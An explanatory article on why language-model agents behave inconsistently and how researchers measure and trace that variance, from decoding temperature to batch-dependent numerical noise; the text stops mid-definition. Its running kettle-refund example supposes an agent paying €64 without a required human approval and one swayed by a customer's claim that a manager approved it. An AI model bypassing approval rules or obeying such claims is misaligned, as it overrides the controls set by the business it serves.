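# Sources of Incoherence in Language-Model Agents and Whether Engineering Removes Them

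## How language-model agents are built and what counts as incoherence

A language model is a program that takes in text and estimates which piece of text comes next. A language-model agent runs such a model in a loop, with software that turns the model's text into actions, such as a database query or a payment, and feeds the results back as new text. An agent can be incoherent in several senses. It may treat two identical requests differently, contradict something it wrote days earlier, or make choices that fit no single ranking of the outcomes. Researchers disagree about how much of this incoherence better engineering can remove, and some of the disagreement comes from treating faults with different causes as one fault.

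*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why agents vary, follows a support agent through a refund dispute. A longer version of that case shows all the parts involved. On Monday a customer tells a shop that her kettle, order A173, arrived cracked and asks for her €64 back. The shop's agent can look up orders, issue refunds, offer store credit or pass the case to a human. On Tuesday the agent replies that she will get a full refund once she sends a photograph. She sends it on Wednesday, and on Friday she writes again to ask where the money is.

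### From text to the next token

Models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. For any input, the model computes one raw score z for every token in that vocabulary. A formula called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Hydari and Iqbal give a toy example with a vocabulary of four tokens, each standing for a whole action: look up the order, escalate the case, ask a clarifying question, or deny the request. Scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 become probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. The decoder, the routine that picks the token, can always take the most probable one, so that the agent always looks up the order, or it can draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, so that the agent escalates immediately in about one run in five. The decoder then appends its pick to the input,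 and the model scores the vocabulary again, until the reply is complete. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible twenty-token continuations, so replies that differ in one early token can go on to differ in many later ones.

A model produces the same scores whenever it has the same weights (the numbers it learned in training), the same input and the same numerical conditions. Chance enters with the decoder, and even then a run repeats exactly if the software starts its pseudo-random number generator from the same seed. Hydari and Iqbal therefore think it is imprecise to call a model inherently stochastic, as others discussed below do.

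A model call is also stateless, meaning that nothing from it carries over to later calls unless something outside the call stores it. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes language models as functions whose output depends only on their input, "memory-less between calls". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) expresses the same property as p(y | x), a distribution over continuations y given a prompt x. For example, if an agent makes a promise on Tuesday and the promise is missing from Friday's input, the output of Friday's call cannot take it into account.

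### The loop around the model

The software that does the storing is the harness. It assembles the model's input, runs the tools and keeps the notes. Hydari and Iqbal describe one round r of an agent as a chain:

Sᵣ → Yᵣ → Aᵣ → Oᵣ → Sᵣ₊₁

Here S is the agent's state, which includes the user's goal, the conversation so far, any retrieved notes, the available tools and the condition of the outside world. The harness writes part of this state as text and sends it to the model, which returns the output Y. The harness parses Y into an action A, carries it out, receives an observation O and updates the state. On Monday, Y might be a short structured text that names the lookup tool and the order number. The harness runs the query, the database returns a delivery date and a price of €64, and the harness adds both to the conversation before it calls the model again.

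The state therefore contains more than the model receives. The harness selects what to pass on because every model has a context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account in one call. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists the window of OpenAI's GPT-4o as 128,000 tokens, while a text of 500,000 words takes about 670,000. Larger windows only partly solve this, because agents can fill them quickly. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates that an agent recording its computer work as screenshots fills a million tokens in half an hour or less.

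An episode is one continuous run of an agent, from an initial context until the run ends or is reset. If the shop's harness closes each conversation overnight, the kettle case spans several episodes. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long running AI agent problem* quotes Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, as saying that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". Only text that the harness saved and put back can link Tuesday's promise to Friday's reply.

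### Three kinds of incoherence

Suppose the shop restores everything to Monday morning, with the same message, order record and tools, and runs the agent a hundred times. With the toy probabilities, about 64 runs look up the order, 20 escalate, 14 ask a question and 2 refuse. Differences in behaviour between repeated runs from the same starting conditions are called run-to-run variance. The conditions must be exactly the same. If somebody updated the order database between two runs, or the harness fetched a different paragraph of the returns policy, the model received different inputs, and it may well have been right to respond differently.

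Contradiction over time can occur within a single history. Suppose the agent promises a full refund on Tuesday, then on Friday offers store credit and says the shop never gives refunds on kettles. This reversal is a contradiction only if nothing relevant to the decision has changed in between. If a photograph received on Wednesday shows that the kettle came from another shop, the agent should withdraw its offer.

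An agent can also make choices that no stable set of preferences explains. For example, when offered pairs of remedies for the same cracked kettle, it might pick a refund over store credit, store credit over a replacement, and a replacement over a refund. No ranking of the three remedies produces those picks. The agent might make them every time without contradicting any earlier statement, and each looks sensible until the three are compared. In a milder case, the agent's pick changes when the harness lists the same two remedies in the opposite order.

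An agent can be coherent and still be wrong. If a shop allows returns for thirty days after delivery but the agent counts from the date of the order, it will refuse a refund in every run for a kettle that spent five weeks in the post, even if the customer writes on the day it arrives. A metric that counts agreement between runs would give this agent a perfect score. Runs can also differ without any of them being wrong. One may open with an apology and another with thanks for the message, or one may check the delivery date before the price and another after, and both pay €64. Hydari and Iqbal separate variation in surface form from variation in action for this reason. The amount of text that differs is a poor guide to which kind of variation has occurred. A database query for customers whose status is "active" differs by only a few tokens from one for customers whose status is "active" or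 "pending", but the two lead to refunds for different customers.

### Perrier and Bennett's case that the fault is built in

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that incoherence is inherent in the technology. They hold that for a system to count as an agent in the ordinary sense, an observer must be able to tell it apart from its surroundings. It must also stay the same agent within a run and across restarts, and it must not contradict itself in how it is described or in what it does. They name four properties of language models, which they call "pathologies", that make these conditions hard to meet.

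Statelessness and stochasticity are the missing memory between calls and the randomness in output described earlier. The other two properties concern language. Semantic sensitivity means that small changes in wording can produce large changes in output. For example, "refund me" and "I'd like to return this" may lead to different remedies, and an angrier message may bring out a different persona, one of the many characters a model can simulate. Linguistic intermediation means that everything reaches the model as text, so the kettle, the customer and the agent's own job are all descriptions in the input. A customer who types "your manager has already approved this" therefore changes the only account of events the model receives.

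Perrier and Bennett argue that giving an agent a memory does not guarantee coherence: "Memory is just another form of context." A database of past conversations never updates the model. The harness retrieves some passages and adds them to the input, so the agent's continuity depends on which passages are retrieved, and the model can still contradict them. Perrier and Bennett treat tools and planning modules the same way. Tools help by requiring fixed formats and leaving an audit trail, but the model still picks the tool by generating text, and a plan is also text that stands in for a state.

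This describes the mechanism correctly, but it doesn't settle whether memory can do the job, since a fact that reliably appears in the input may be all the agent needs. *Dude, Where's My State?* (Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea using tasks in which an agent has to recall earlier results. It removed some of those results from the agent's context, then restored the missing value, added an irrelevant value of equal length, or added nothing. Across four models, accuracy on the affected steps was 100% with the right value, 0% with the irrelevant one and 11.3% with nothing added. The tasks tested simple recall, however, and had none of the ambiguity of an everyday quarrel.

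Getting the right context in place at the right moment is harder. Perrier and Bennett's follow-up paper, *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026), makes their worry more precise by distinguishing stored information from active information, which is present in a way that can affect the next model call. Suppose the shop requires a human's approval for refunds above €50. On Friday the harness searches its notes for passages that resemble "where is my money?" and finds Tuesday's promise but not the approval rule, so the agent pays out €64. If someone asks the agent a minute later what its limit is, the harness finds the rule and the agent recites it perfectly.

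Their two-line proof that this can happen makes one requirement active only on even-numbered steps and another only on odd-numbered steps. Any two consecutive steps then contain both, so the agent passes a test that checks each in turn. But no single step contains both, so any action that depends on the two together fails. The proof shows that such agents are possible, and Perrier and Bennett leave measuring how common they are to future work. Their definitions also allow for a fix, because a setting in the harness counts as active. For example, a refund tool that rejects any payment above €50 without a sign-off works whether or not the model has read the rule.

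Perrier and Bennett's (2025) own experiments, in *Agent Identity Evals*, give the position only modest support. They tested simulated agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a small model, in five set-ups and scored how well each kept its identity. The agents scored zero in all five for stating their assigned name and role, but often scored perfectly on stability across sessions. Surprisingly, agents with a retrieval system, which searches stored notes for relevant passages, were no more stable on the identity measure than agents with none, and they wrote worse plans. That fits the suspicion that stored text can distract agents from the task or confuse them about it. But models of the same family wrote the target plans and graded the answers, and Perrier and Bennett call for further experiments.

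In their position paper, Perrier and Bennett conjecture that harnesses cannot eliminate the pathologies without giving up the breadth that makes language models useful. They compare this to the trade-off between bias and variance in statistics, where a more rigid model varies less but fits fewer situations. They offer no proof or measurements. In the kettle example, the shop seems to give up little breadth, because it can fix which payments are allowed and leave the wording of the apology free. The conjecture is more plausible for open-ended work such as programming, where the text is the action, so a rule that fixes the action also fixes the text.

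### Objections, and the view that these are engineering gaps

Perrier and Bennett answer two objections. One is that the pathologies are nothing special, because a model's weights store information much as a memory does and its answers to the same question rarely differ wildly. They reply that nobody can say exactly where in the weights a given memory is stored, and that the output is unreliable anyway. Only the second point has force, because nobody can say exactly where a person's brain stores a given memory either, and employers still rely on what people remember.

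The other objection is that identity does not matter so long as the agent does its job. They concede more here, accepting that how much harm the pathologies do is largely an empirical question and that future models might have some form of state built in. But they expect the consequences to be considerable in complex, high-stakes planning. They also reject the comparison with people and companies, which change all the time without anyone doubting that they are agents. They argue that a person persists however others describe her and a company persists through law, while an agent of this kind has only its text.

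*AI Wellbeing* (2025), a philosophical argument about the welfare of AI systems, takes a different view of that text. It starts from agents that keep written files of their beliefs, desires, plans and observations, such as the characters in the simulated town of Smallville, who record what they observe, score their memories for importance and write a plan for each day. It argues that these files have the functional role of beliefs and desires because the program around the model specifies how they enter into each decision. Both sides agree on how the files work, but they disagree about whether a file that the model has to reread can hold a belief. An engineer doesn't have to settle that question, because either way the kettle's owner gets her refund only if the file is accurate and the harness uses it.

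People who build agents tend to see the agents' faults as fixable. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says that harnesses encode assumptions about what a model cannot do alone, and that these assumptions become outdated as models improve. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended tasks too early as its context window filled, so Anthropic's engineers added resets to the harness. *Prosaic Continual Learning* makes a similar case about memory, reporting that newer models use written notes better than older ones and predicting that the trend will continue. This prediction is based on experience with a few models, and the paper acknowledges that some still bring irrelevant notes into their answers.

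*From Craft to Constitution* (2025) takes a middle position. It treats the model as a new kind of hardware whose odd properties are "fundamental, unchangeable", and recommends designing around them, for instance by putting a checking layer between the model's output and any tool that can do damage. For the shop, this is much the same advice as the engineering view gives, at least until a better model arrives.

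### What a repair does, and which limit it meets

The dispute is easier to handle if we ask whether each repair removes the cause, reduces its effects or moves the problem elsewhere. A decoder that always takes the most probable token removes random sampling, which is one cause of variation between runs. A payment cap in the refund tool limits the damage without removing the cause. A file of notes moves the problem elsewhere. The agent no longer loses Tuesday's promise when the conversation closes, but it now depends on someone or something to record the promise correctly and retrieve it on Friday.

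How much a repair can fix also depends on where the limit comes from. Some limits come from the product or interface. For example, the harness may delete the agent's notes each night, or the provider may offer no way to set a random seed. The same model behind different software would not have these problems.

Other limits come from frozen weights. Deployed models lack continual learning, the updating of weights from new experience after deployment. After six months of refund cases, the model is the same as it was on the first day, and anything gained from those cases has to be given to it as text. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that informed people disagree widely about how serious this is. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel calls it a "huge huge problem", and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agrees. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is more hopeful. Long context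 windows might turn part of the limit into an interface problem. Epoch AI estimates that 10 billion tokens would hold eight months of computer work recorded as screenshots, and that about 40 million might hold several months if text and audio are enough.

The last group of limits applies to any finite agent, however it is trained. *Computability of Agentic Systems* (2026) proves that a language model with a finite context is computationally equivalent to a finite state machine, a device with a fixed number of possible states. Mehrotra and colleagues give a test for whether an agent has enough memory. They group together all histories that call for the same future behaviour. If there are N groups, the agent must have access to at least log₂ N bits about its past. With fewer bits, two histories that require different behaviour leave the agent in the same state, so it must respond wrongly to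 at least one of them.

The shop is far below this limit. A hundred open cases with four possible promises in each give 4¹⁰⁰ groups, which take 200 bits, or 25 bytes, to tell apart. Real coding work needs more memory, but Mehrotra and colleagues found no significant link between peak memory demand and failure in 3,592 runs of the coding agent OpenHands, after controlling for run length and task difficulty. Having enough memory didn't guarantee success either. In one of their controlled tasks, the agent could store all sixteen results it might need. It scored 0.934 when the harness kept exactly those sixteen, and 0.410 when the harness followed the common rule of discarding the least recently used items.

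## Measuring inconsistency and tracing it to a source

In that last test, Mehrotra and colleagues changed only the rule for discarding stored results, so the rule explains the gap in scores. The same method works for other suspected causes of incoherence. A tester runs each task many times from identical conditions, compares the runs, then changes one suspected cause while holding the rest fixed.

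The tester first has to decide what counts as a failure. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a reliability claim is meaningful only if it comes with a definition of failure, stated operating conditions and documented evidence. The kettle shop might decide that a run fails if it pays the wrong amount or skips a required approval. Its test cases should include some that the returns policy barely covers, because an agent may handle routine cases the same way every time but unusual ones inconsistently.

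One run can also change the starting conditions of the next. If the first run refunds €64 and the refund stays in the database, the second run starts with a customer who has already been refunded. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) avoided this problem by giving agents only tools that search and read a fixed set of documents. An agent that makes payments or edits files needs a fresh copy of its environment for each run.

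### Scoring outcomes and actions

The simplest measures use only success and failure. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, the variance of its outcome is p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, divide the variance by this maximum and subtract the result from one to get outcome consistency:

C = 1 − p(1 − p) / 0.25 = (2p − 1)²

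C is then averaged over all tasks. An agent with p = 0.5 scores 0, one with p = 0.8 scores 0.36, and one with p = 1 scores 1. An agent with p = 0 also scores 1 because it fails every time.

Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that approves a refund in three out of five identical requests and denies it in the other two. It scores 0.04 for consistency. An agent that solves the same 60% of tasks every time and always fails the rest has the same accuracy but scores 1. It is also much easier to manage, because its owner can learn which tasks not to give it.

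The score is too high when there are few runs. Five runs can't split evenly, so an agent with p = 0.5 scores 0.2 on average instead of 0. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their earlier preprint misstated the calculation, so the formula should come from the later version.

Two related measures are pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 real software issues. One agent, DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of them in a single attempt on average, with a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If the agent had a 34.4% chance of solving each issue, those two figures would have been about 88% and 0.5%. The agent therefore solves some issues almost every time and others almost never, and chance matters mainly for the issues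 in between.

Success rates don't show whether an agent took the same steps in each run. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) defines two measures of this. One, tool-sequence similarity, compares the lists of tools used in two runs. It takes the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one list into the other, divides by the length of the longer list and subtracts the result from one. If the agent looks up the order, reads the policy and issues a refund in one run, but skips the policy in another, the lists differ by one deletion out of three tools, so the similarity is 0.67. The final score averages this over all pairs of runs.

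Argument consistency compares the details the agent passed to each tool in two runs. At each step, it is the number of details the two calls share divided by the number of distinct details across both. Suppose one run refunds order A173, amount €64, reason "cracked", and another refunds order A173, amount €64, reason "arrived damaged". They share two of four distinct details, so they score 0.5. A third run that refunds €46 for the same order, with the reason "cracked", also scores 0.5 against the first, although it underpays the customer by €18.

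Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, try to fix this by comparing meanings. A language classifier judges each pair of actions and assigns a distance d of 0 if each implies the other, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 otherwise. The divergence from a starting state s is the expected sum over two independent runs:

U(s) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ d(aₜ, a′ₜ) ]

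Here aₜ and a′ₜ are the two runs' actions at step t, and γ is a number below one that gives later disagreements less weight. A good classifier would treat "cracked" and "arrived damaged" as equivalent and €64 and €46 as contradictory. But the method still pairs actions by step, so two runs that check the price and the delivery date in opposite orders can count as disagreeing.

### What repeated runs have found

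Yagubyan gave six models 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact's address and sending her an email, and ran each model ten times on each task, for 1,140 recorded runs. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so the variation had to come from the model calls. The agents mostly used the same tools in the same order (tool-sequence similarity averaged 0.87) but were less consistent in the arguments they gave those tools (argument consistency averaged 0.69).

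Only variation in which tools the agent called, and in what order, predicted failure. Yagubyan found that combinations of model and task with a tool-sequence similarity above 0.90 succeeded in 90.2% of runs, compared with 61.2% for those below it. Argument consistency had no significant relation to success, and Yagubyan concludes that variation in arguments is harmless, as when one run searches for "Alice" and another for "alice".

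That conclusion is too broad. The scoring rules failed any run that left out a required tool, so part of the link between tool sequences and success follows from the scoring. The rules also checked only certain arguments. In a shop, a wrong argument, such as an incorrect amount or a query for the wrong group of customers, can be the only mistake in a run. The models are also old: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, a smaller version of each, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B.

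Mehta tested somewhat newer models, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, along with the older Llama 3.1 70B. Their makers have since replaced these too. Each model answered 200 questions that require combining facts from several documents, ten times each, for 8,000 runs. Over ten runs on the same question, Claude averaged the fewest distinct action sequences, 2.3, and Llama the most, 4.2. Accuracy was 82–87% on questions where a model used at most two sequences and 41–65% where it used four or more.

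Difficulty explains much of this gap, because a hard question can both make the runs disagree and lead to wrong answers. Among the easy questions, the gap fell from 45.3 points to 16.5 for Gemini and from 32.8 to 6.8 for GPT-5, and it disappeared for Claude. Disagreement between runs is therefore better evidence that a question is hard than that inconsistency causes errors.

Disagreement between runs is still a useful warning. When Mehta accepted an answer only if three runs agreed, accuracy rose to 87–88% for three of the models, but 38–46% of the questions went unanswered. For Gemini, accuracy rose by only about one point. Disagreement was also a better sign of failure than the models' own confidence ratings in all three models that Mehta compared this way.

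Rabanser and colleagues tested whether reliability has kept pace with capability in 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each model five times on every task from two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant that can browse the web and handle files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and they used only the 26 tasks that earlier researchers had checked for errors. Their overall reliability score combines consistency, resistance to disturbances and the ability to anticipate failure. Over 24 months of releases, the score rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, although the newer models were substantially more accurate.

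Outcome consistency stayed low for every model. The agents tended to use a similar mix of actions from run to run but in different orders, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that large models can solve a task in more ways, so their runs vary more.

The formula may account for some of the lag. When an agent's success rate on a hard task rises from 0.1 to 0.5, its outcome consistency falls from 0.64 to 0. Agents pass through this low-scoring range as they improve on hard tasks, so a benchmark full of tasks they are just starting to solve will make them look inconsistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent, but point out that current agents are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks. Even if the formula explains the low score, an agent that gets only half of a shop's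 refunds right is a serious problem for the shop.

The newest models in that study were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. *ChiProgramBench* (2026) provides limited evidence on later ones. Its agents rebuild circuits by experimenting on their pins, with two runs for each of 18 tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 passed both runs on six tasks, with or without guidance about the circuit's function. GPT-6 Astra passed both on five tasks without the guidance and seven with it. The two runs' scores differed by 7 to 16 percentage points on average, depending on the model and setting. Two runs are too few to estimate a success rate for any one task, but they show that results still vary between runs.

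### Changing one source at a time

Repeating a whole pipeline measures the total variation in its results but doesn't show where that variation comes from. *MemCode* (2026) reports six runs of a memory system on the same 1,540 questions, with scores between 77.86% and 78.70%. The runs used temperature zero, at which the decoder always takes the most probable token. The remaining differences could come from the hosted model service, from borderline cases in writing memories and answers, or from an automatic judge that scores borderline answers inconsistently.

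To separate the sources of inconsistency, a tester needs to control everything that reaches the model. Hydari and Iqbal suggest saving the exact input that the harness built and replaying it, with recorded tool outputs in place of live databases. The tester can then change one item at a time.

| Suspected source | What to change | What to hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | The number that starts the random generator | Server, complete input, tool outputs |
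| Serving conditions | The server, or the other requests it is processing | Seed, complete input, tool outputs |
| Memory contents | The notes in the input, such as the €50 approval rule | Request, tools, set of seeds, server |
| History length | The amount of irrelevant earlier conversation | Relevant facts, request, tools, set of seeds |
| Assigned character | The description of the agent's role and manner | Request, policy, tools, set of seeds |

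The first comparison should be between runs with identical settings and the same seed, to measure how much verdicts vary when nothing is deliberately changed. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) found that, on a server that processed requests in batches, a new seed changed 6.7–15.1% of the verdicts on four agents, while a rerun with the same seed changed 1.4–6.3%. The server therefore accounted for part of the variation that a simple comparison of seeds would have attributed to the seed. Verdicts can also differ between servers with identical settings. In one control, two servers used the same seed, but one had compiled its plan for the model's calculations and the other had loaded a saved plan. Their verdicts differed in 116 of 397 cases.

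Fixing the seed may do little to make a commercial service's output repeatable. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) describes sending a byte-identical request 50 times with the same seed. The first three replies contained three different programs. Of the 50 programs, 18 (36%) reproduced the simulated environment exactly, compared with 14 out of 25 (56%) when the seed varied. These samples are too small to tell whether fixing the seed affected the success rate.

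*The Price of an Explanation* (2026) reports a similar test on a program that searches for solutions with a model's help. Eight runs with the same search seed and the same starting samples still gave different scores on 23 of 120 tasks. The study also describes a useful way to compare two versions of such a system when each can search only a little. Both get the same starting samples, so a lucky draw helps both equally.

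Bjarnason and colleagues changed only the temperature and found that setting it to zero did not reduce the spread in any of their agents' scores, so random token choice can't have been the only cause. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero to leave only variation that doesn't come from random token choice. However, providers don't let users set it for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Those models ran at their default settings, so their results may include variation from random token choice.

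A tester who changes one source at a time can miss causes that act only in combination. Suppose that when the approval rule is missing from Friday's input, the agent pays the €64 under some seeds and asks a human under others. When the rule is present, it always asks a human. A tester who varies the seed only with the rule present will conclude that the seed has no effect. Repeating the seed test both with and without the rule would reveal the effect.

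### Splitting the variance

Once the tester has success rates for each condition, simple arithmetic gives each source's share of the variation. Suppose the agent's memory is equally likely to be in either of two states. With the right notes in its input it succeeds with probability 0.9, and without them with probability 0.5. Its overall success rate is 0.7, so the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The law of total variance splits this into the average variance within each state and the variance between the two success rates:

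within states: (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 2 = 0.17

between states: ((0.9 − 0.7)² + (0.5 − 0.7)²) / 2 = 0.04

The memory state accounts for 0.04 of the 0.21, or 19%. The other 0.17 comes from whatever still varies when the notes are fixed, such as the seed or the server. A related split is the basis for error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance rather than consistent bias.

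Supplying the right notes every time would raise the success rate from 0.7 to 0.9 and cut the variance to 0.09, a much larger fall than 0.04. Supplying the wrong notes every time would raise the variance to 0.25, so the agent would become less consistent even though the tester had removed a source of variation. The 0.17 is the average of these two variances. The success rate in each state should always appear next to the split, because a share of 19% on its own may make the notes look unimportant.

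These estimates need more runs than most tests include. With ten runs in each state, the measured gap in success rates has a standard error of about 0.18, so a true gap of 0.4 could easily be measured as 0.2 or 0.6. The tester also has to repeat the work after a repair. Pan and colleagues advise retesting the affected parts whenever the model, prompt, tools or workflow change, because evidence from the old configuration may no longer apply.

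### What repeated runs miss

Repeated runs can't expose an error that the agent makes every time. In Mehta's study, each model was consistently wrong on 5.5–10% of the questions. These questions made up 61% of Claude's errors but only 25% of Llama's, so repetition was less effective at catching the mistakes of Claude, the more consistent model. In *ChiProgramBench*, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max had small gaps between runs only because both runs scored close to zero. Rewarding consistency can also make an agent worse. When Abichandani and colleagues trained small models to diverge less, one model's results on a test case varied less, but its average progress on that case fell from 0.375 to 0.125.

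Some variation does no harm. In Yagubyan's study, fewer than 5% of final replies matched word for word, even when the agent used the same tools in the same order. Rabanser and colleagues note that a brainstorming tool should produce different ideas each time, and that an agent that can take several routes may cope better with unexpected obstacles. They suggest leaving route consistency out of the overall score where this flexibility is valuable.

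The task itself can also cause variation. Yagubyan included vague requests such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", which an agent can reasonably handle in several ways. Argument consistency on these was 0.52, compared with 0.72 on clearer tasks. A tester can check whether vagueness is the cause by making the request more specific and rerunning it. *ContractBench* (2026), which used a simulated clock, fixed seeds and temperature zero, also found that variation depended on the task. Eight tasks produced most of the variation between runs and the other 25 were close to deterministic, a pattern that an average over all the tasks would have hidden. It attributes the variation to the agents' choices under tight deadlines or limits on how often they could call a tool.

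A bigger gap is that identical reruns can miss contradictions over time. A hundred reruns of Monday's conversation can't show whether the agent will break a promise it makes on Tuesday. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that averages can also hide changes within a run. If half the agents in a repeated game switch from cooperating to refusing while the other half do the opposite, the average rate of cooperation stays the same. Identical reruns also don't test whether an agent sticks to a choice it never wrote down, or gives the same answer to a reworded request.

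The *Agent Identity Evals* of Perrier and Bennett add measures for some of these cases. One, called identifiability, is the share of fresh copies of an agent that give the expected name and role. Another, continuity, is the share of later questions that the agent answers correctly from information it received earlier in the session, such as an ID number from the first turn. A consistency score covers rewording, and persistence compares how the agent describes its identity, commitments and goals in successive sessions. Recovery measures how far corrections bring a disturbed agent back to its original state:

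R = 1 − d(corrected, original) / d(disturbed, original)

Here d is the distance between two descriptions. If a misleading message moves the agent's description 0.4 from the original and a correction brings it back to 0.1, its recovery is 0.75. Perrier and Bennett also tracked parts of the description separately. In one run, the agent's stated role had changed considerably by the sixth turn, while its catchphrase had stayed much the same.

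Persistence is the measure closest to the kettle dispute, but its formula is flawed. It divides the distance between neighbouring sessions by the largest distance between any two sessions in the test. With only two sessions these distances are the same, so almost any difference gives a score near zero, whether the agent broke its promise or reworded it. Even with more sessions, the distance between contradictory texts can be small. For example, "I will refund the €64" and "I will not refund the €64" differ by only one word. Perrier and Bennett recognise this problem and suggest using software trained to detect contradictions. But the test would still compare only what the agent writes about its commitments, and an agent can describe a promise correctly without keeping it. A more direct test would restart the shop's agent on Friday from its saved state, with no new facts about the kettle,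 and record whether it pays the €64.

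## Random token choice and numerical noise, and what it costs to remove them

A shop that restarts its agent from the same saved state may see it pay the €64 in one run and offer store credit in the next, because the decoder can choose tokens at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The software divides every score by the temperature T before it applies softmax:

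pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose the model is choosing between two tokens, "refund" with a score of 2.0 and "credit" with a score of 1.5. At temperature 1, "refund" has a probability of 0.62. At temperature 0.5, the gap between the scores doubles and the probability rises to 0.73. At temperature 2, it falls to 0.56. Temperature changes how often the decoder picks "refund", but "refund" remains the more likely token.

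The decoder gives each token a stretch of the range from 0 to 1 as long as its probability, then draws a random number and picks the token whose stretch contains it. Suppose that at temperature 1, "refund" covers 0 to 0.62 and "credit" covers the rest, so a draw of 0.70 picks "credit". At temperature 0.5, "refund" covers 0 to about 0.73, so the same draw picks "refund". Reusing a seed repeats the draws, but the chosen token can still change if the probabilities change.

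For Hydari and Iqbal's four-action support agent, the probability of looking up the order falls from 0.869 at temperature 0.5 to 0.637 at 1 and 0.453 at 2. At temperature 2, the agent refuses the customer outright in about 8% of runs. Two other settings remove unlikely tokens before the model samples one. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With top-p at 0.9, the support agent could still look up the order, escalate or ask, but never refuse.

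The formula divides by T, so it is undefined at T = 0. Software that offers a temperature of zero therefore usually switches to greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Hydari and Iqbal warn that this can make the text repetitive.

### Why temperature zero may not repeat

Greedy decoding should give the same text every time, but on most servers it doesn't. Thinking Machines Lab tested this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025. It sent one prompt 1,000 times to vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models on servers, and got 80 different replies.

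The differences start with rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because rounding discards the 0.1, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A model's scores depend on very long sums, so adding the terms in a different order can change the scores slightly.

A customer's reply can depend on how many other people are using the same server. The server processes requests from many users together, in batches, and the size of the batch affects how a graphics chip (GPU) divides up its sums. When the batch is small, the software often splits each long sum into parts, computes them side by side and then adds the partial results. With a larger batch it may split them differently or not at all. The Thinking Machines researchers found that this is the main reason results vary, because "the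 load (and thus batch-size) nondeterministically varies" (quoted in Willison 2025). A common explanation is instead that a GPU runs many calculations at once and they finish in an unpredictable order, but most of the operations in a model give identical bits when repeated on identical data. The programmer Simon Willison notes that varying load also affects results on other kinds of chip.

Numerical noise usually changes the scores very little, and it changes a greedy choice only when two tokens are almost tied. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recipe that has reached "sugar, flour, and". If "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499, a rounding difference can reverse their order, and the model then continues the recipe from "butter" instead of "eggs".

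Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured the noise in token probabilities. They ran four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters on NVIDIA and Huawei chips, varied the other requests in the batch, and compared only tokens that followed identical text. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 changed noticeably, while those close to 0 or 1 changed very little. Softmax partly explains this. In a choice between two tokens, a small change δ in the gap between their scores changes the probability by about p(1 − p)δ, which is 0.25δ at p = 0.5 but only 0.01δ at p = 0.99. The results were similar for all the models and chips, so Fu and colleagues suggest that a model's sensitivity to noise depends mainly on how often its next token is uncertain and how much text it generates. They also point out that the noise matters at higher temperatures, because it shifts the probabilities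 and the same random draw can then pick a different token.

*LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) shows how one changed token affects the rest of a reply. The researchers ran 350 requests one at a time on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, then ran them again on a busy server. The two replies to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched for all 512. Once a token differed, most pairs diverged almost immediately.

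### Making the arithmetic repeat

The simplest fix is to process every request alone, but Gond and colleagues say this severely reduces how much text a server can produce. Another fix is to store numbers in 32 bits instead of 16. Fu and colleagues cite earlier work in which this made results more stable but doubled memory use.

Thinking Machines instead rewrote the operations so that they always add in the same order. An operation with this property is batch-invariant. Bao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *God Does Not Play Dice*, give a formal definition. If K(B)ₓ is the output that operation K produces for request x in batch B, then K is batch-invariant when

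K(B)ₓ = K(B′)ₓ

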